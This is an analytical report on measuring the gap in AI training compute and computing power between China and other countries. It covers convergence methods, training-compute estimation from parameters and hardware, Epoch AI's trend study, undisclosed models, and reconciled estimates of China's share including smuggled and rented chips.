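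Using a more complete database for 68 countries, Herrendorf and colleagues did not find the convergence Rodrik had reported between 1990 and 2018. The two databases still gave different results for the same 48 countries over the same ten years, so the choice of countries and dates could not explain the difference. In the older data, measured productivity tended to grow faster where coverage of workers had fallen. Rodrik's result disappeared once Herrendorf and colleagues removed the countries with large falls in coverage.

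In their case, a loss of coverage raised measured productivity. For totals of AI compute, we would expect a gain in coverage to create false growth. Suppose a database records 100 units of compute in a follower's data centres in the first year and 250 in the second. Of those 250 units, 150 are at sites that were already listed and 100 are at sites that researchers discovered in the second year. But 80 units were already running at the newly discovered sites in the first year. Recorded compute grew by a factor of 2.5, while the true total grew from 180 to 250, a factor of about 1.4.

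The best check is to record when each site began operating as well as when it entered the database, and then revise the earlier total. A quicker check is to count only sites listed in both years, which gives a factor of 1.5 here. That method leaves out sites that are actually new, so it can understate the growth of a follower building many such sites. Analysts can also apply Herrendorf and colleagues' check by removing the countries or companies whose coverage changed most and seeing whether the trend remains.

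### A "leader" that changes from year to year

Some comparisons define the leader as whichever country or company is largest in each year. Baumol's ratio, which fell from eight to two, used Australia as the leader in 1870 and the United States in 1979. De Long's table of incomes per person shows how much the definition matters for Japan.

| Leader | Leader's income ÷ Japan's, 1870 | Leader's income ÷ Japan's, 1979 |
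|---|---|---|
| Largest in each year | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| Australia throughout | 5.9 | 1.1 |
| United States throughout | 3.2 | 1.4 |

Japan gained on every definition, but by very different amounts. In AI, the definition could reverse the result. If company X grows from 100 units to 150 and company Y from 60 to 240, a follower that doubles gains on X but loses ground to the largest company, whose level rises from 100 (X) to 240 (Y). Uncertain estimates also distort the comparison, because the company that appears largest is more likely than the others to have been overestimated.

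Calculating the gap against both a changing leader and a fixed one exposes the problem. A changing leader suits questions about distance from the frontier, and a fixed leader suits questions about a particular rival. Analysts can also avoid choosing a leader by comparing every pair. Smith describes a study that did this for national output per person from 1961 to 2000 and found signs of convergence in at most 370 of 4,851 pairs, or 7.6%, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Such tests often miss slow convergence and need longer data series than AI has yet, but analysts can still tabulate each pair's ratio over time.

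### Growth that slows with size

If growth slows as developers get larger, a follower can grow faster than the leader every year and still remain the same number of years behind. This would happen, for example, if the follower took exactly the same path as the leader, one year later.

| Year | Leader | Follower | Relative gap | Backward lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 10 | 8 | 1 year |
| 2 | 320 | 80 | 4 | 1 year |
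| 3 | 640 | 320 | 2 | 1 year |
| 4 | 960 | 640 | 1.5 | 1 year |

The parity formula, applied to growth between years 1 and 2, would put the two companies level in year 4, but the follower is still a year behind then. The relative gap has narrowed, but only because growth slows along the path both companies follow. A constant backward lag shows this, as does comparing the companies' growth at the same size instead of on the same date. Each took one year to grow from 80 units to 320.

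Growth does not necessarily slow as a firm gets larger. Smith mentions Gibrat's law, the proposition that a firm's growth is independent of its size. If the law holds, small firms have no tendency to catch up. An analyst can test for slowing by splitting each developer's history into shorter periods and checking whether its growth factor falls as it gets larger. If the factor falls, a forecast that holds the follower's early growth rate constant will give a parity date that is too early.

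A follower may also level off well below the leader. Smith cites an estimate that the Chinese economy as a whole is closing the gap to its own long-run productivity level at a rate of 8% a year, but that this level is only 46.7% of the American one.

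## Have followers' training runs grown faster than the leaders'?

At the country level, followers' training runs have mostly not grown faster than the leaders'. From late 2021 to early 2025, the compute used in Chinese developers' largest training runs grew about threefold a year, while the compute used in the largest runs elsewhere grew four- to fivefold a year. Some individual followers did catch up in those years, most clearly the American company xAI. Since 2025, the leading US laboratories have disclosed so little about their models that outsiders can no longer measure the gap reliably.

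### Estimating training compute

Developers seldom publish the number of operations in a training run. Analysts usually calculate it from the size of the model and the amount of data it learned from:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or word fragments it processes. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter.

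The formula for training compute should include only the parameters that a model uses for each token. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, contains 896 sub-networks called experts and sends each token through 16 of them, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026). The model has 2.78 trillion parameters but uses only 104.2 billion for each token (*Deconstructing the Kimi K3 Report*, 2026). Using the total would overstate the training compute 27-fold. Rankings by total parameters, like the one in Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*, are therefore a poor guide to the size of a training run.

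Analysts can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the chips' combined peak speed by the running time and by utilisation, the fraction of that speed the chips achieve. This method helps when a company has revealed the size of its cluster but not of its model, although analysts then usually have to guess the utilisation.

### DeepSeek-V3 by both routes

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives enough detail to try both. DeepSeek-V3 activates 37 billion parameters per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

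6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

For the hardware route, DeepSeek reports 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training, the main stage of training, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. That is about 54 days. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips but the same arithmetic speed. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* uses a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, which is the H100's 16-bit rating. At full speed, the chips would have performed:

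(2.664 × 10⁶ hours) × 3,600 seconds × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The two methods agree if utilisation was 35%, which is normal for a large run. An analyst who knew only the chip-hours and assumed 30% to 40% utilisation would have estimated 2.8 to 3.8 × 10²⁴. But DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit format, for which the chips' peak speed is twice as high. Applying 35% to the 8-bit peak would have doubled the estimate.

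DeepSeek supplied the numbers for both methods, so their agreement shows that its account is consistent but doesn't independently confirm it. Later training stages brought the total to 2.788 million chip-hours. If the chips did as much computation per hour in those stages, the total was 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the figure in Epoch AI's table of notable models. This figure excludes DeepSeek's earlier research and experiments. Most developers use more compute for such work than for the final run.

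The parameter formula also reproduces Epoch AI's figure for Kimi K2, Moonshot AI's July 2025 model. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens, which the formula converts to 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The formula covers only pre-training, so analysts have to add any large later training stage separately. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on V3, and Epoch AI's figure for R1 is 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 18% above V3's.

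### Epoch AI's study of January 2025

In January 2025, Epoch AI used such estimates to compare the growth of training compute in China and elsewhere. Its database held 2,361 models, of which 2,233 had both a publication date and a compute figure. Epoch AI counted a model as Chinese if at least one of its developers was headquartered in China, which divided these into 485 Chinese models and 1,748 others. It used the full database instead of its narrower list of notable models because Chinese models had been less likely to qualify as notable.

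To track the largest training runs, Epoch AI identified the Chinese and non-Chinese models that ranked in their group's top ten by training compute when they were released. It then kept only language models and multimodal models (which also handle images or sound) released since 2018, leaving 49 Chinese models and 60 others. Because this method selected models by their rank at release, it avoided the hindsight that De Long criticised in studies of national income.

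Epoch AI then fitted straight lines to the logarithm of training compute, so a constant growth factor appears as a constant slope. Each group's line could change slope once. Epoch AI tried every month with at least ten models on each side as the date of the change, and also tested lines that jumped upward at that date. It compared the results using a statistical score that balances closeness of fit against complexity. When two kinds of line scored almost equally, it chose the one that better predicted the compute of models left out of the fit or, if those predictions were also close, the simpler one.

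The Chinese line changed slope in October 2021, and training compute grew 2.9-fold a year after that. The line for the rest of the world had no break and rose 4.8-fold a year. Other reasonable choices gave somewhat different rates:

| Method | China | Elsewhere | Relative gap multiplied each year by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's preferred fit | 2.9 | 4.8 | 1.66 |
| Best score, without the further checks | 3.5 | 4.3 | 1.23 |
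| Rolling largest model instead of top ten | 3.1 | 4.2 | 1.35 |

The relative gap widens in every row, so the parity formula gives no future date for China to catch up. The speed of the widening is much less certain than its direction.

Epoch AI repeated the procedure, including the search for a break, on 1,000 resampled versions of the data to obtain 90% confidence intervals. Resampling measures how much the result depends on which models are in the data, but it can't correct errors that affect a whole group, such as figures that are consistently too low. Epoch AI acknowledged that its coverage of Chinese models might be worse, though it expected few omissions among the largest. It had to infer the compute of 11 important models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from their test scores. Adding them did not noticeably change the growth rates.

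### Two years behind, or 1.4

Epoch AI stated the distance as a forward lag. If Chinese training compute kept growing 2.9-fold a year, it would take about two years to reach the level of the trend elsewhere in January 2025. The relative gap at that date was therefore about 2.9², or 8.4. Looking backward from the same gap gives:

backward lag = ln(8.4) / ln(4.8) ≈ 1.4 years

At the faster Chinese growth rate of 3.5-fold a year, the forward lag falls to about 1.5 years. This implies a relative gap of 6.5-fold, and a backward lag of about 1.2 years if growth elsewhere was 4.8-fold a year.

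Chinese models were closer to US models in test scores than in training compute. Epoch AI found that since 2023 their scores had trailed those of US models by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

Projecting the growth rates backward puts the two trend lines only about 1.6 times apart in October 2021. China was therefore near the frontier then, and its position in early 2025 reflected three years of slower growth rather than a late start.

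### Why the largest run is an unstable measure

Comparing only each side's largest training run is simpler than a statistical analysis, but it can mislead, as Epoch AI's table of notable models up to September 2025 shows. The figures are in units of 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Date | Largest Chinese run so far | Largest run elsewhere so far | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | 1.0 (ERNIE 3.0 Titan) | 2.0 (FLAN 137B) | 2 |
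| End of 2022 | 1.0 (ERNIE 3.0 Titan) | 2.7 (Minerva) | 2.7 |
| End of 2023 | 1.3 (Qwen-72B) | 50 (Gemini 1.0 Ultra) | 38 |
| End of 2024 | 36 (GLM-4-Plus) | 50 (Gemini 1.0 Ultra) | 1.4 |
| September 2025 | 36 (GLM-4-Plus) | 500 (Grok 4) | 14 |

China almost catches up in a single year if the comparison starts in 2023 and ends in 2024, but it falls far behind if the comparison starts in 2024. Both results depend on one Chinese model, Zhipu AI's GLM-4-Plus, and on a few very large training runs elsewhere.

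Runs further down the rankings give a steadier comparison. At the end of 2024, the fifth-largest run outside China was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 27 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Excluding fine-tuned variants, the fifth-largest Chinese run in the table was a ByteDance run, at 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The ratio of about 7 is close to the 8.4 implied by Epoch AI's trend lines. Other countries had about a dozen runs near the frontier, while China had two and few just behind them.

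The answer is different again for individual developers, because a single company can raise money and concentrate its chips on one run. xAI's Grok-1 used about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in November 2023, a seventh of the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4. Fifteen months later, Grok 3 used about 120 times as much as Grok-1, which moved xAI from follower to leader on this measure. Grok 3 was the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP in the data behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

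The French company Mistral AI matched GPT-4's estimated training compute of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP with Mistral Large 2 in July 2024, a backward lag of 16 months. Epoch AI lists the training compute of Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, as unknown, so we can't tell from that model whether the lag has grown.

### Did the projection hold?

The most useful new evidence on Chinese developers comes from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro activates 49 billion parameters and was pre-trained on 33 trillion tokens. The formula gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times the figure for V3 roughly a year and a half earlier. DeepSeek's training compute therefore about doubled each year, slower than the Chinese trend in Epoch AI's study.

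Moonshot AI's grew faster. Kimi K3 activates more than three times as many parameters as K2, so every trillion training tokens took about 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP. The total depends on the number of tokens:

| Tokens used to train K3 | Training compute (FLOP) | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 15.5 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | K2's token count |
| 33 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | DeepSeek-V4-Pro's token count |
| 58 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Compute of GLM-4-Plus |
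| 800 trillion | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Compute of Grok 4 |

Moonshot AI released K3 a year after K2. If it trained both models on the same number of tokens, its training compute grew 3.3-fold in that year. If it trained K3 on at least 23 trillion tokens, the growth matched or exceeded the 4.8-fold trend outside China. K3 could only have matched Grok 4's training compute by using about 24 times as many tokens as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is implausible.

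Raw compute also understates how much Moonshot AI improved. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* cites an efficiency gain of roughly 2.5 times over K2. Leading US laboratories have also become more efficient, so this doesn't establish that Moonshot AI narrowed the gap.

Epoch AI's forward lag implied that between mid-2026 and early 2027, Chinese training compute would reach the level that the rest of the world had reached by January 2025. The ten largest runs outside China at the end of 2024 had used between 1.6 and 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-V4-Pro falls short of that range, and K3 falls within it if Moonshot AI trained it on at least 26 trillion tokens. The projection is therefore plausible for China's largest runs, but two models are too few to show that China's top ten as a whole has kept pace with it.

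The largest known training run has not grown in a year. In July 2026, Epoch AI still named Grok 4, released a year earlier, as the largest. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) is a forecasting question on whether anyone will reach 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027. That threshold is twice Grok 4's total. If the largest runs had kept growing 4.8-fold a year, one would have reached it about five months after Grok 4's release. Either the largest runs have grown much more slowly than that, or developers have not disclosed the bigger ones.

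The study's growth rates imply a 10- to 21-fold gap in training compute by late 2026. Grok 4 (July 2025) used 14 times as much compute as GLM-4-Plus (August 2024). That ratio falls within the projected range, but it is weak evidence about 2026 because both models are from earlier years.

Some evidence suggests that growth really has slowed. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 was trained with 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a third of its estimate for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that large AI companies have put a lot of compute into experiments to find better training methods before committing to long runs. Grok 4's developers pre-trained it on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not judge it much better than GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

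### When leaders don't disclose

The leaders' figures are also the least reliable. In its comparison of US and Chinese models, Epoch AI grades its compute estimates by confidence:

| Model | Developer | Estimate (FLOP) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | Confident |
| GLM-4.5 | Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | Confident |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Likely |
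| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Speculative |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | Confident |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative |
| GPT-5.1 | OpenAI | none | Unknown |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | none | Unknown |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | none | Unknown |

Training compute is easier to estimate for open-weight models than for closed ones, because anyone can download an open-weight model and count its parameters, and the developer often publishes the number of training tokens. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b has a confident estimate, while Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max has only a speculative one. But most leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so most of the missing figures are for American models.

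Analysts have to estimate the training compute of closed models from indirect evidence. Anthropic suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and from this Epoch AI estimated 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The top of that range is about nine times the bottom, a difference as large as the gap between China and other countries in the January 2025 study. For Claude Opus 4, Epoch AI made a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP based on the likely compute of smaller Claude models. Its comparison of US and Chinese models lists Opus 4's compute as unknown, so whether Opus 4 counts as one of the largest runs depends on which list an analyst uses.

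Epoch AI inferred compute from test scores for 11 models in its study. This fills some gaps in the data, but it assumes that models with similar scores used similar amounts of compute. A laboratory with more efficient training methods will therefore appear to have used more compute than it did. And if most of the leader's figures come from test scores, the compute gap partly repeats the gap in scores and is no longer separate evidence.

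Leaving out undisclosed models can make a follower seem to catch up. Suppose the leader's largest run grows from 100 units of compute to 400 while the follower's grows from 10 to 30. The ratio between them rises from 10 to about 13. If the leader stops publishing after its first run, the largest known figures become 100 and 30, and the measured ratio falls to about 3.3. Random errors can also create false catch-up, through Galton's fallacy, but non-disclosure by the leader biases the measured gap downward, and a larger sample does not correct that bias.

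Country shares have the same weakness. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg adds up the training compute of notable models by country for each year, using Epoch AI's data to August 2026. The totals include only models with a numerical compute estimate, so even a very large American model without one adds nothing to the US share. Poleg describes the result as the composition of a selected dataset and warns against reading it as a census.

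Disclosure was already incomplete before 2025. Epoch AI's study of compute thresholds had compute figures for only 44 of the 70 notable base models of 2023. The same study projected about ten models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026, but Epoch AI's table, which runs to September 2025, contains three. Missing estimates and smaller training runs would both produce a shortfall, and their effects can't be distinguished by counting known models.

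Comparing only open-weight models would put both sides on an equal footing. Two such models, gpt-oss-120b and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, used almost the same compute, at 4.9 and 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But Epoch AI found that open-weight models generally use less compute than the largest closed ones, so we can infer little from this comparison about the biggest American runs.

A safer approach is to treat the leader's last known run as a minimum, give its date, and show undisclosed models as ranges instead of dropping them. Followers can hide large runs too, since some Chinese developers keep their best models closed. Data on chips can narrow the estimates for both leaders and followers, because hardware limits what a developer could have trained even when it publishes nothing about the model. For example, DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s, running at the speed they achieved on DeepSeek-V3, would need almost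 23 years to perform as many operations as Grok 4's training run.

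## How much AI computing power does each country have, and why do the estimates differ?

The United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's AI computing power. Estimates of China's share range from just over 5% to about 15%, mainly because analysts disagree about which chips to count as China's. Smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad make the largest difference.

| Method | China's share | US share | Assigns compute by |
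|---|---|---|---|
| Listing AI clusters (March 2025) | 15% | 75% | Location |
| Dividing chip sales among owners (end of 2025) | Just over 5% | Over 70% for five companies alone | Ownership |
| Customs and production records (since 2022) | About 10% | 72% | Location |
| Adding up every source of chips (April 2026) | 14% | No estimate | Use |

### Listing clusters

The first row comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which collected public information on about 500 clusters, or groups of AI chips on one campus that can train large models. A cluster qualified if its rated speed was at least 1% of the fastest cluster's when it began operating. The researchers found clusters through company announcements, an existing ranking of supercomputers, records of notable AI models and web searches. They then added up the rated speeds for 16-bit arithmetic in each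 country.

Epoch AI maintains the data. In a later version, the United States has 74.5% of the computing power of the 417 clusters with a known country, starting date and speed. China has 14.1%, the European Union 4.8%, Norway 1.8% and Japan 1.4%.

The list covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI compute, and the coverage is uneven. It includes at least a fifth of all H100s but less than 4% of Google's TPUs, which lowers the American total. It includes only about 2% of the chips Nvidia designed for sale in China, which lowers the Chinese total.

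Epoch AI estimates that the list captures about 15% of the compute of major US companies and about 20% of China's. We can correct for this by dividing each country's share by its coverage. If coverage everywhere else is also 15%, China's share falls from 14% to 11% and the US share rises to 77%.

Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese figures in these data as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. That is reasonable for China's total, but China's share may not be too low, because the data also greatly understate the American total.

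Epoch AI warns that any country's share could be wrong by five percentage points or more. That margin is larger than the European Union's listed share, so the ranking below China is very uncertain. A single large site can also change that ranking. According to Epoch AI's list of large data centres, DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia had about 280,000 H100e in January 2026, which was about 1.4% of the world's compute at the time and the same as Japan's share of the listed clusters.

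The shares exclude the largest entries for the Gulf and India because they are still plans. These entries include a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and a one-gigawatt data centre that Reliance Industries is building in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### Dividing chip sales among owners

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) starts from estimates of how many chips the largest designers have sold. It then divides those chips among owners using company accounts, capital spending, analysts' estimates and evidence about large data centres. Because it starts from total sales, this method doesn't depend on anyone announcing a cluster.

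Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, a quarter of the total. The full American share must be higher, because other American companies such as xAI also own chips.

Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than each of the largest American owners did. The figure covers Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that customers in mainland China bought. It leaves out smuggled chips, chips from smaller Chinese designers and any capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad.

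### Following chips through customs

Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips, so nearly every other country has to import them. Epoch AI used customs records to estimate where the chips ended up and added production data for the chips China makes itself. The 72% and 10% given earlier for chips since 2022 come from this estimate.

Like the list of clusters, this method assigns compute by location, but it doesn't require data on individual sites. Its weakness is smuggling, since chips that reach China without an accurate declaration may be counted in another country or not at all.

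### Rebuilding ChinaTalk's total

ChinaTalk tried to count every chip that Chinese companies can use, wherever it is and however they got it. Its total of 2.8 million H100e has four parts:

| Source of chips | Central estimate (H100e) | Range (H100e) | Top of range ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 1.4 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 7.0 |
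| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 2.0 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 3.0 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 2.7 |

The legal purchases are the most certain part, because the sellers are public companies whose filings show much about their sales to China. H20s make up nearly half of this part. The H800, which China could buy until October 2023, adds another 116,000 H100e. Most of the uncertainty is about the older A100, which Nvidia sold worldwide without a separate version for China.

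Huawei accounts for about 701,000 H100e of the Chinese-made chips. Nine smaller designers supply the other 204,000, led by Alibaba's chip unit T-Head with about 70,500. Company reports give a fair idea of how many chips these firms have sold, but converting those numbers into H100e is less certain. The chips' rated speeds may also overstate their performance in practice. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

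Rented capacity is the largest part and the hardest to check. ChinaTalk set a range for each known project, mostly in Southeast Asia, and added a multiplier for undiscovered arrangements. It then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each uncertain number thousands of times and records the spread of the totals. ChinaTalk asked the four large American cloud companies how much of their capacity serves Chinese customers, but they gave no figures.

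It is also unclear what Chinese developers can do with the rented chips. ChinaTalk argues that the delay in sending data over long distances probably rules out large training runs. A reader commenting on the article disagrees and suggests that restrictions on sending Chinese user data abroad are the bigger obstacle. The reader's view seems more plausible for training, because the chips in a training run communicate mainly with one another inside the data centre.

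### Which part is most uncertain?

Rented capacity has the widest range, spanning 1.2 million H100e, followed by smuggled chips at 1.15 million. Together they account for more than three-quarters of the width of the total range. Relative to the central estimates, smuggled chips could raise the total the most, by nearly 900,000, and rented capacity could lower it the most, by about 430,000.

ChinaTalk's 90% confidence range of 1.8 to 4.8 million is probably too wide. Its ends are the sums of the four lower limits and the four upper limits, so the total could reach either end only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. If the errors are unrelated, the usual approximation is to square the distance between each limit and its central estimate, add the squares and take the square root. This gives a range of about 2.2 to 4.0 million, or 11% to 20% of the world's compute. But some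 of the errors may be related. For example, if Chinese companies rented more compute than expected, they may have had less reason to buy smuggled chips.

ChinaTalk is somewhat reassured that its second article, which works from demand, also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two authors compared their results only after finishing. But the second article's total varies threefold across its range for utilisation, so the two methods could easily have agreed by chance.

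### How many chips were smuggled?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 is well inside that range. Smuggled chips made up about a third of the compute in China under Epoch AI's central estimate, and more than half at the top of its range.

Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many AI chips had been smuggled into China, measured in H100 equivalents. The first added up publicly alleged cases, which come to about 282,000, then adjusted for false allegations, chips that never arrived and undetected smuggling to reach a central estimate of 530,000. The second multiplied the estimated number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles, which gave 700,000. The combined estimate of 660,000 is above the midpoint of the two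 because both distributions have a long tail of high values.

The largest unknown is what share of smuggling has been detected. Epoch AI's central assumption is about a quarter, with a range of 10% to 80%. If all the alleged cases were real and complete, the total would be about 350,000 H100e at a detection rate of 80% and 2.8 million at 10%. The total for known cases also depends heavily on two of them, which account for nearly nine-tenths of the compute. Similarly, ChinaTalk raised its 2025 figure from 240,000 H100e to 312,000 after news of a single alleged scheme.

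The two estimates differ less in the number of chips than in how powerful they assume the chips to be:

| Through 2025 | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI | Epoch AI ÷ ChinaTalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 378,000 | 466,000 | 1.2 |
| H100e | 452,000 | 663,000 | 1.5 |

Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer B200s and B300s, a larger share than ChinaTalk assumes. Each B200 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so the assumed mix of chips has a large effect on estimates of smuggled computing power.

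ChinaTalk's conversion for 2024 is also rough. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled, and ChinaTalk counts each one as one H100e. But CNAS assumed that about a third were A100s, which have roughly a third of the H100's rated speed. Epoch AI's conversion of the CNAS estimate gives 103,000 H100e.

The similar chip counts are weaker evidence than they appear, because an error in CNAS's work would affect both ChinaTalk's and Epoch AI's results. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS estimate, and Epoch AI reused CNAS's assumptions about sellers in one of its two methods.

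### Reconciling the estimates

Adding the parts of ChinaTalk's estimate one at a time shows where most of the disagreement comes from. The third column gives China's share after each addition, out of a world total of 20 million H100e, and the remaining columns show which chips each method includes.

| Chips | H100e | China's share so far | Clusters | Owners | Customs | ChinaTalk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
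| Bought legally | 463,000 | 2.3% | At listed sites | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Made by Huawei | 701,000 | 5.8% | At listed sites | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Made by other Chinese firms | 204,000 | 6.8% | At listed sites | No | Probably | Yes |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 9.1% | At listed sites | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 14.2% | No | No | No | Yes |
| Published share | | | 15% | Just over 5% | About 10% | About an eighth |

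The first two rows cover nearly the same chips as the ownership estimate, and their running share of 5.8% is close to that estimate's result of just over 5%. Including all chips inside China raises the share to 9.1%, close to the 10% from customs and production data. Epoch AI's higher estimate of smuggling would raise it to 10.1%. Rented chips make up the remaining difference from ChinaTalk's total of 14% of the world's compute, which the article rounds down to about an eighth.

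These three estimates are therefore compatible. The ownership figure matches the first two rows partly because ChinaTalk took many of its chip counts from Epoch AI. The customs estimate is a better check because it starts from different records. But if it misses most smuggled chips, the close match is partly luck, and the true share located in China is higher than 10%.

The 15% estimate from listed clusters fits less well. It covers only chips located in China, for which the running share is about 9%, so its similarity to ChinaTalk's 14% is a coincidence. Correcting for coverage lowers it to about 11%. Some of the remaining difference may arise because the cluster data are from early 2025 and China's share by ownership has fallen over time.

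The estimated ratio of American to Chinese compute depends heavily on the method. The United States has five times as much compute as China in the cluster data, about seven times as much in the customs data and about 14 times as much when we compare the five American companies with all Chinese owners. 80,000 Hours gives a ratio of 16, close to the ownership result. ChinaTalk gives no American share, but even if the United States used every chip that China does not, its compute would be only about six times China's.

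### How fast is the world total growing?

The world's AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. Growth was fastest in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity added each quarter grew roughly sixfold that year, before slowing to a doubling every nine months. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

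The world total grows 3.3-fold a year, or about 35% in three months, so a country's share is meaningful only if its amount and the world total refer to the same date. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported the 15 million total in January 2026, and ChinaTalk used Epoch AI's newer figure of 20 million in April. Dividing China's 2.8 million by the older total would have given a share of 19% instead of 14%.

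The world total is also slightly too low for calculating China's share. Epoch AI counts chips from five designers, and Huawei is the only Chinese one, while ChinaTalk's total for China includes nine others. Adding the 204,000 H100e from those nine to the world total lowers China's share by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

### Can China's share fall while its compute grows quickly?

Like the relative gap, a country's share of world compute changes according to how fast its compute grows relative to the world's. If a country with 9% of the total doubles its compute while the world's triples, its share falls to 6%. Epoch AI found that China's share by ownership has decreased over time, but its announcement doesn't include an earlier figure. ChinaTalk's numbers can be used to make a rough estimate of one.

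By the end of 2023, China had legally bought A100s, A800s, H800s and a few AMD chips totaling about 218,000 H100e. Nearly all the other chips in ChinaTalk's count came later, including the H20s and the Huawei chips. If the world total grew 3.0- to 3.3-fold a year, as assumed in the table, it was 1.8 to 2.2 million H100e at the end of 2023.

| Chips counted as China's | End of 2023 | End of 2025 | Growth factor per year | Share of world total |
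|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases and Huawei chips | 218,000 | 1.16 million | 2.3 | From 10–12% to 6% |
| The same plus smuggled chips | 218,000 | 1.62 million | 2.7 | From 10–12% to 8% |
| The same plus smuggled and rented chips | 218,000 or more | 2.64 million | 3.5 or less | From at least 10–12% to 13% |

In the first row, China's compute more than doubles every year while its share of the world total falls by roughly half. The real growth was probably a little slower, because the starting figure leaves out any chips that Chinese companies had produced before 2024. Legal purchases of Nvidia chips stopped in 2025, and Huawei's output, measured in computing power, is less than 4% of Nvidia's expected output for 2026. Epoch AI reports that the five large American companies raised their share of the world total from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025.

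Including smuggled chips makes the fall smaller. The third row could show a rise, because it is calculated as if Chinese companies rented nothing abroad at the end of 2023. If they were already renting more than about 25,000 to 75,000 H100e, their share fell on this measure too. ChinaTalk does not estimate rented capacity for earlier years, so we can be fairly confident that the share of computing power China owns fell, but not that the share it uses did.

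### Horinger and Colossus 2

Individual data centres are easier to observe than national totals. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had a capacity of about 81,000 H100e in August 2026. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, had about 1.1 million, so Horinger had roughly 7% as much.

Both figures are estimates. For Horinger, analysts checked satellite images for finished buildings and for moving fans on the cooling towers, which suggest that a building is operating. They estimated the site's power from its cooling equipment and its computing capacity from the chips it probably uses, Huawei's 910B and 910C. Images can't show which chips are inside or how heavily they are used. The Colossus 2 figure is a projection for July 2026 from Epoch AI's list, where the last observed value, from April, was 560,000.

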